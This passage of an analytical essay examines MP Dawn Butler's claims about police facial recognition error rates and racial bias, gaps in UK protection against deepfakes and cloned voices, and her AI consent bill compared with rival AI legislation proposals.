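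The comparison does not work because the two rates are based on different groups of people. One in 6,000 is Mansfield's estimate of how often an innocent person triggers an alert by walking past a camera. The stop and search figure covers only people officers searched. For a fair comparison, Philp should have counted only people the system flagged. He could also have divided unsuccessful searches by everyone who walks past a police officer, but that would have given a tiny number too.

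Philp already had better figures, which he had given in *Criminal Justice Bill* (Philp, 2024), a letter he wrote as policing minister to the Labour MP Jess Phillips. The letter corrected his earlier claim that two deployments in Croydon had produced 17 alerts, all accurate. There were 30 alerts, one of them false, and 15 arrests. One false alert in 30 is 3.3 per cent, which makes facial recognition about 21 times better than stop and search on his figures, not 4,500 times. That is still a large advantage, but it shrinks if success means an arrest, since only half the alerts led to one.

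The letter also contradicts what he later told MPs about the law. In it, he said the Court of Appeal had set no specific level of accuracy in Bridges. He may have taken the figure of one in 1,000 from the false alert rate of an older version of the software.

The two ways of counting errors gave extremely different results for British Transport Police in 2026. The force scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got a single alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its error rate was therefore 0.0003 per cent of faces scanned, or 100 per cent of alerts. The Metropolitan Police had the same rate per scan in the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts from more than three million faces. However, the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*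 (2025) attributes 962 arrests to that year's deployments, so false alerts can have made up only about 1 per cent of the force's alerts.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Share of scans | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, Croydon, December 2023 | not given | 1 | – | 3.3% |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | about 1% at most |
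| British Transport Police, London stations, 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

People need the rate per scan to decide whether to walk past a camera, but they need the rate per alert to judge what officers should do after an alert, which is Butler's main concern.

Butler was also careless with numbers, telling Philp that about 0.5 per cent of scans misidentified somebody while admitting that she could not remember the statistic. At that rate, three million scans would have produced 15,000 false alerts. Her figure is close to the share of alerts that are false, which SW Londoner puts at 0.56 per cent for the Metropolitan Police in 2025, down from 87.5 per cent in 2020.

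At the May 2023 hearing she called the system "81% incorrect", and a month later she told the Commons that its results were "86% incorrect". Chiswick did not recognise the first figure. The second may come from the Oxford Circus deployment in the table, where only one of eight matches was correct. The Verge Today's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week* gives a false identification rate of 86 per cent for that deployment. Neither figure described the system as it was in 2023. Chiswick reported four true alerts and no false ones from that year's six deployments. Four alerts are also too few to prove much, because a system that got half its alerts wrong would still get four in a row right one time in 16.

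Butler also said that the force's own report had found bias in identifying Black and Asian women. Mansfield's results suggest such a bias for Black women, but the system recognised Asian women better than any other group.

### False alerts in London by ethnicity

Eight of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

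Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a disparity, but they are enough to raise doubts about that answer. Suppose a third of the people scanned were Black, well above their share of London's population. If everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the 10 false alerts would involve Black people only about one time in 300. Even if half the people scanned were Black, this would happen about one time in 18.

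The force's claim could still be true if measured against a different baseline, such as the make-up of its watchlists. But then the watchlists would be part of the explanation, and Chiswick had told Butler that the force did not analyse them by ethnicity.

### The Police National Database results

The clearest evidence of racial bias concerns retrospective searches. Police run about 25,000 facial searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds around 19 million custody images. In 2023 Mansfield told MPs that retrospective recognition with the NEC software was 100 per cent accurate and so showed no bias. But that result covered only searches for people who were in the test database, so it did not measure whom the software returns when the person sought is missing.

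The National Physical Laboratory measured this for the national database's own software, made by Cognitec, and the government published the results on 4 December 2025. The researchers reused the earlier photographs of 401 of the participants, along with about 180,000 custody images. In 3,914 searches, they left the right person out of the database, so any match above the threshold was false. The table gives the percentage of those searches that produced a false match. Its last row shows how often the system found people who were in the database.

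| Group | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Correct person found, all groups | 91.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

At 0.8, the rate was 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for White people. Campaigners often say the software is 100 times more likely to produce a false match for an Asian face than for a White one. That multiple is uncertain because the White figure is based on very few errors, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

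The laboratory estimated whose custody photographs would come up as false matches if the police searched for people in proportion to national arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would account for 1 per cent of searches but 9 per cent of the false top matches, while White men would account for 69 per cent of searches and 29 per cent of the false top matches. This is very close to what Butler means by automated discrimination. The laboratory also found that the mix of people the police search for can affect the outcome more than the software's bias, which supports her point about building on existing policing.

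The government's *Summary* (2025) says that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", and that it finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, that level of accuracy requires a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, and the bias is clear at those thresholds. A threshold of 0.9 would have removed the false matches in the test but missed about 8 per cent of the people being sought. The police therefore seem to have been using a setting that favoured more matches over fewer errors, much as Butler had feared with live recognition.

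Jones told Parliament in January 2026 that the Home Office had received the initial findings in March 2024. That was eight months before the Westminster Hall debate, in which MPs argued about bias without any published results for the national database. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

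By the time the Home Office published the results, it had bought a replacement algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant difference between groups. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the police reissued their training and guidance. Two weeks later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary about racial bias and children on watchlists, as the CADE Project's *UK human rights committee questions police use of facial recognition on children* reports.

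Jones's reply did not satisfy the Joint Committee on Human Rights. In a second letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), dated 19 March, the committee asked whether forces were still using the old algorithm, whether they had to keep the new one at its unbiased settings, and how many people the police had arrested after a false match. The question about settings matters most, because an algorithm that can run without significant bias is only an improvement if the police run it that way.

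Ministers' main defence is that no decision rests on the software alone, because a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every match. The inspectorate's November 2026 report shows that these checks sometimes fail. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before they acted on it. Others made too few enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that users were submitting images that were blurred or showed several faces.

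## Consent over a person's face, voice and data

Butler also applies the idea of consent to generative AI, which can produce a video or recording of someone who never took part in it. She pressed ministers on this in two written questions a few days apart in December 2025.

### Two questions about deepfakes

She first asked DSIT how it was protecting the public and MPs from deepfakes, impersonation and misuse of identity. Kanishka Narayan replied on 9 December. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that the Online Safety Act, which puts duties on social media and some other online services, covers deepfakes shared on those services if they are illegal or harmful to children. His only specific examples were sexual. He said that sharing an intimate deepfake without consent is a crime and that the government had also legislated against making one.

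Butler then asked about deepfakes that are not sexually explicit. On 17 December Narayan said the government was exploring ways to detect AI-generated content. He said online services had duties over impersonation "where it amounts to an existing offence", such as false statements about an election candidate. He also cited data protection law, which requires anyone who processes personal data to do so lawfully, fairly and transparently.

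In his second answer, Narayan named no law against impersonation as such. The duties he described apply only when there is some other offence, so they do not cover an impersonation that breaks no criminal law. Detection tools may show viewers that a recording is fake, but they do not give the person in it the power to have it removed.

### A cloned voice in an advert

Butler has since given the example of someone using your voice to make it sound as if you endorsed a product. Suppose a company clones a Brent bus driver's voice from videos the driver posted online and uses it to advertise a mattress. The mattress is real, and the advert contains nothing insulting.

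*The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, describes UK protection as a patchwork. The table shows how the main parts of that patchwork apply to the driver.

| Law | What it protects against | Would it help the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate image offences | Sexual deepfakes | No |
| Election law | False statements about candidates | No |
| Fraud | Dishonest false statements made for gain | Perhaps, but more clearly if the mattress were a scam |
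| Consumer law | Adverts that mislead buyers | Indirectly, if a regulator acts for the buyers |
| Defamation | Serious harm to a reputation | Probably not |
| Passing off | Trading on someone else's goodwill | No, unless the driver is well known |
| Performers' rights | Misuse of a recorded performance | Probably not, because the speech is new |
| Data protection | Unlawful or unfair use of personal data | Probably |

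A celebrity would have a stronger case than the bus driver, who has no goodwill for the law of passing off to protect. In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won a passing-off case against the radio station Talksport, which had doctored a photograph so that he seemed to be listening to the station.

Data protection law is therefore the driver's best hope, and Narayan was right to mention it. But it does not always require consent. A company can rely on other legal grounds, and the driver would have to complain to the regulator or go to court to show that they do not apply. Private individuals who use someone's data for purely personal purposes are exempt. Butler's claim that people have "not much" protection is too pessimistic about sexual images but about right for an unknown person whose voice is used in an advert.

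### Questions about who holds the data

Butler has also asked which companies hold people's data or build the government's technology. Ministers gave her one clear denial and two partial refusals.

In July 2025 Butler asked whether Palantir and Faculty would have access to NHS patients' DNA data. Karin Smyth, the health minister, said that the NHS Federated Data Platform, provided by a Palantir-led consortium, processes no DNA data, and that Faculty "had no access" to it under any contract with her department or NHS England. Her answers were narrower than Butler's questions, which covered future access and government contracts in general. Parallel Parliament's text contains no promise that access will not change, and nothing about Palantir's other contracts.

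Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, answered the question about the Rwanda scheme's IT system in January 2025. She said the government wanted to put as much of the scheme's money as possible towards clearing the asylum backlog. She did not name any contractors, citing commercial sensitivity among other reasons. Commercial sensitivity can be a good reason to keep a price secret, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a supplier's name.

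Saqib Bhatti's answer on the Counter Disinformation Unit in March 2024 was more informative. He said the unit had become the National Security and Online Information Team in October 2023 and dealt with threats from foreign states, risks to elections, and AI and deepfakes. He withheld the cost because he said disclosing it would help hostile actors, but that reason is weak, since a single annual total would reveal little. The answer also offers little help to the bus driver, because the team looks for deepfakes that threaten national security.

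### Grok and the digital bill of rights

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the AI tool on the social media platform X, to turn ordinary photographs of women into sexual images. In *As AI develops at an eye-watering pace and abuse increases*, Butler cites research estimating that Grok made 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 41 per cent of the posts contained sexualised images of women. X took more than a week to agree to remove the feature, and at first suggested that paying subscribers could keep it.

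The government had legislated against making such images, as Narayan had told Butler a month earlier, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force. Although she welcomed their decision to speed this up, Butler argued that it was not enough. She wrote that a law aimed at one technology goes out of date almost at once, so Parliament should instead protect the person through a "digital bill of rights" based on dignity, bodily autonomy and consent, with duties on users, platforms and AI developers.

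The Grok case supports part of this. The harm came from a product decision, and punishing users one at a time would have been a slow way to stop millions of images. But it is weaker evidence that Parliament needs a general bill of rights, because a specific offence already covered the conduct and the main problem was that nobody could use it yet. Butler's own experience is better evidence. She has received racist AI-generated images of herself on X, and the intimate image offences don't cover racist images that are not sexual.

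She also wants Parliament to revisit whether all users should have to verify their profiles. Mandatory verification would make abusers easier to trace, but it is in tension with her other views because everyone else would have to hand over more personal data, quite possibly to the companies she distrusts.

### The Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill

Her bill of autumn 2026 turns part of this programme into a legislative proposal. Backbench bills at an early stage may have no published text, as Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* notes. The fullest account of this one is by Butler (2026), in *It's Time the Law Caught Up With AI*, published on 10 November. She writes that she introduced it "recently", without giving the date, the procedure or the stage it has reached, and she reports no reply from the government. She describes four measures:

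- **A consent rule.** Anyone who uses AI to generate a person's likeness would need that person's permission first.
- **Civil action.** The person could sue someone who broke the rule.
- **Criminal offences.** These would cover making or spreading unauthorised likenesses.
- **Duties on AI providers.** Companies would have to deal with users who give their systems commands that break the rules.

The offences are the most drastic part. Butler does not mention any need to prove deception, malice or harm, so a carelessly drafted law could criminalise a teenager who makes a silly video of a friend. The duties on providers are easier to defend, because the company that runs a chatbot can block a command before any image exists. They would work less well for models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer cannot see the commands.

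The bill also departs from her argument in January that laws should not target particular technologies, because it applies to likenesses made with AI. A human impressionist could presumably record the mattress advert without breaching the bill's terms.

### Does the argument for consent work?

Her case for the rule can be set out in five steps:

1. Our faces, voices and identities belong to us.
2. AI lets other people copy them convincingly in a few clicks.
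3. A convincing copy can ruin someone's reputation, livelihood or mental wellbeing.
4. The law gives people little protection.
5. So nobody should be able to make a copy without permission.

The second and third steps are hard to dispute, and the fourth is right about many copies that are not sexual. The first is weaker, because people do not own their faces the way they own a car. Others may describe, draw, imitate and, in most public places, photograph a person without asking.

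The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the third step. If the problem is that some copies do harm, the obvious remedy is a rule against harmful or deceptive copies, not against every copy made without permission. I think the best reply on Butler's behalf is that such a rule would miss some clear wrongs. A sexual deepfake labelled as fake deceives nobody, and the woman in it may not be able to prove any loss. A consent rule would let her act without proving deception or loss.

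Satire is the hardest case for her rule, because a politician has no reason to agree to mockery. Without an exemption, the rule would give MPs, including Butler, a veto over AI caricatures of themselves. American senators have debated the same problem over the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness. According to CMS, Ted Cruz defended the AI campaign videos of Spencer Pratt, a failed candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, which showed Pratt as Batman and Luke Skywalker. Pratt could consent to the use of his own face, but under a consent rule his opponents would also have to agree if a video like that showed them.

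Article 226-8 of the French criminal code, which Chi Onwurah cites in the briefing for her own bill, allows a deepfake that is obviously AI-generated or labelled. A similar exception in UK law would protect most satire, but it would also protect a labelled racist image of Butler, so she would probably want a narrower one.

News reporting needs an exemption too. A broadcaster that shows a fake video of a minister to expose it is spreading an unauthorised likeness. Data protection law already makes allowances for journalism, and Parliament could copy them.

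The dead cannot give permission, so a strict consent rule would forbid every new AI likeness of them, even in a history documentary. Parliament could end the right at death, pass it to the family, or let people leave instructions. Butler has not said which she prefers. The rule would still allow people to have copies made of themselves, as in PoliticsHome's *AI has given me back my voice* (2026).

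### Whether existing law is enough

Defenders of the current law can point out that it already covers the worst cases. *Digital replicas in the UK* (Moore, Gray and Catchpole, 2026), a guide for businesses, summarises the protections against unauthorised copies. A cloned voice that makes offensive remarks may be defamatory, and one that sells a fake investment is part of a fraud. An anonymous fraudster abroad who ignores fraud law will also ignore a consent rule. On this view, people need better enforcement, and a new right would mostly burden film-makers, comedians and others who try to obey the law.

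The point about enforcement is strong, and campaigners for a new right partly agree with it. Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, a petition by the performers' union Equity, calls enforcement of copyright and data protection law "completely lacking". But better enforcement cannot help where there is no right to enforce. The driver knows which mattress company to pursue, but still has only a data protection claim against it.

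The government has moved some way towards Butler's position. In a report on copyright and AI in March 2026, three months after Narayan's second answer, it confirmed that the UK has no general personality right, a legal right to control the use of one's own image, voice or identity. It proposed to explore options, possibly including such a right, and a consultation was due in the summer. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, was still asking when it would start, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026).

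Performers and lawyers have led the campaign for the new right. Equity (2026) called for it after Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, promised to tackle abusive and non-consensual images. Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026) reports that the law firm Mills & Reeve wants separate legislation covering faces, voices and likenesses. Butler names the firm's My Name, My Face campaign as an ally. On 30 November, Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett were among the actors urging the government to act, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026). Famous actors attract attention, but the law of passing off already protects them best, so someone who isn't famous, such as a bus driver, has more to gain from the new right.

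### Rival proposals for an AI law

Several other parliamentarians want to legislate on AI, for quite different reasons.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Target | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill, autumn 2026 | Dawn Butler, Labour | AI copies of a face or voice | Consent, with civil claims, offences and provider duties |
| Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill, September 2026 | Chi Onwurah, Labour | Software models of a person | Explicit consent |
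| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, September 2026 | Alex Sobel, Labour | AI far more capable than people | Preventing its development |
| Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, March 2025 | Lord Holmes, Conservative | AI in general | Common principles across sectors |
| Report of September 2026 | Joint Committee on Human Rights | AI that threatens human rights | An AI bill, a regulator and some bans |

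Onwurah's bill is the closest to Butler's. Onwurah introduced it on 9 September under the Ten Minute Rule, and Howse (2026) judged it unlikely to pass without government support. *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* defines a digital twin as a replica that simulates a person's appearance, their thinking, or both. Onwurah is mainly concerned about the models that companies build from people's purchases, friends and viewing habits to predict what those people will do. Under the bill, children under 13 could not consent to a digital twin, and there would be exemptions for purposes such as educational research and for people who have died.

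Her briefing says the bill will cover deepfakes, but the official summary in UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) refers to software that models "the preferences or behaviours of a person" and does not mention faces or voices. The two bills may therefore overlap less than they seem to. Onwurah's bill is also closer to Butler's questions about Palantir and Faculty, because it deals with the data a company holds, whether or not the company makes a picture from it.

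In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Lord Holmes (2026) calls for a single AI law that is "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused". When the Lords passed an earlier version of his bill, he argued that people have no right of redress where no regulator is responsible for AI decisions. The later version lapsed with the 2024–26 session. A general law could cover the biased systems Butler worries about, which her own bill does not cover, but principles alone might leave the bus driver arguing over what they mean.

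The Joint Committee on Human Rights comes closest to Butler's overall programme. It wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, and bans on the most dangerous uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions. The committee also objects that AI developers can pass liability to the often weaker organisations that use AI. This supports Butler's idea of placing duties on providers, though the committee did not endorse her bill, which came later.

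### ControlAI and extinction risk

Sobel chairs that committee, but his own bill addresses a different danger. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill because it believes superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Butler's alliance with ControlAI might suggest she shares this fear.

Butler's published work gives little support for the idea that concern about extinction explains her alliance with ControlAI. Neither of her 2026 articles on AI mentions extinction, and none of her written questions is about it. She came closest in January, when she wrote in an aside that AI tools do not act independently, "well yet at least", but her point was about the men who use Grok to abuse women. ControlAI has also campaigned for a ban on deepfakes, which is a simpler explanation for the alliance.

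### The government's position on a general AI law

Ministers have become less definite about an AI bill since Butler began asking for legal protections. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, said the government planned to consult on AI legislation later that year. In January 2026 Narayan said only that the government "does not speculate on legislation" ahead of future sessions and that existing rules applied, according to Parallel Parliament. When an MP asked in June for an AI bill to tackle gender-based violence, Narayan pointed to the Online Safety Act.

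The government also preferred that Act when the Lords voted in March to make it a crime to develop or supply chatbots that produce certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains that ministers wanted to extend the Act's regulation to AI services instead. Butler's provider duties could fit that approach, but her new offences would be harder to include. Westminster Brief records that when peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister mentioned a "regulation for growth Bill", which suggests the government's priority was economic growth.

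A new prime minister took office that month and promoted Narayan to Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with the right to attend Cabinet. His post is split between the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department. Ian Murray handles the creative industries and online safety at the culture department. In her October letter, Dinenage asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. It is also not obvious which minister would take on Butler's bill, which concerns both AI companies and people's rights over their own image.
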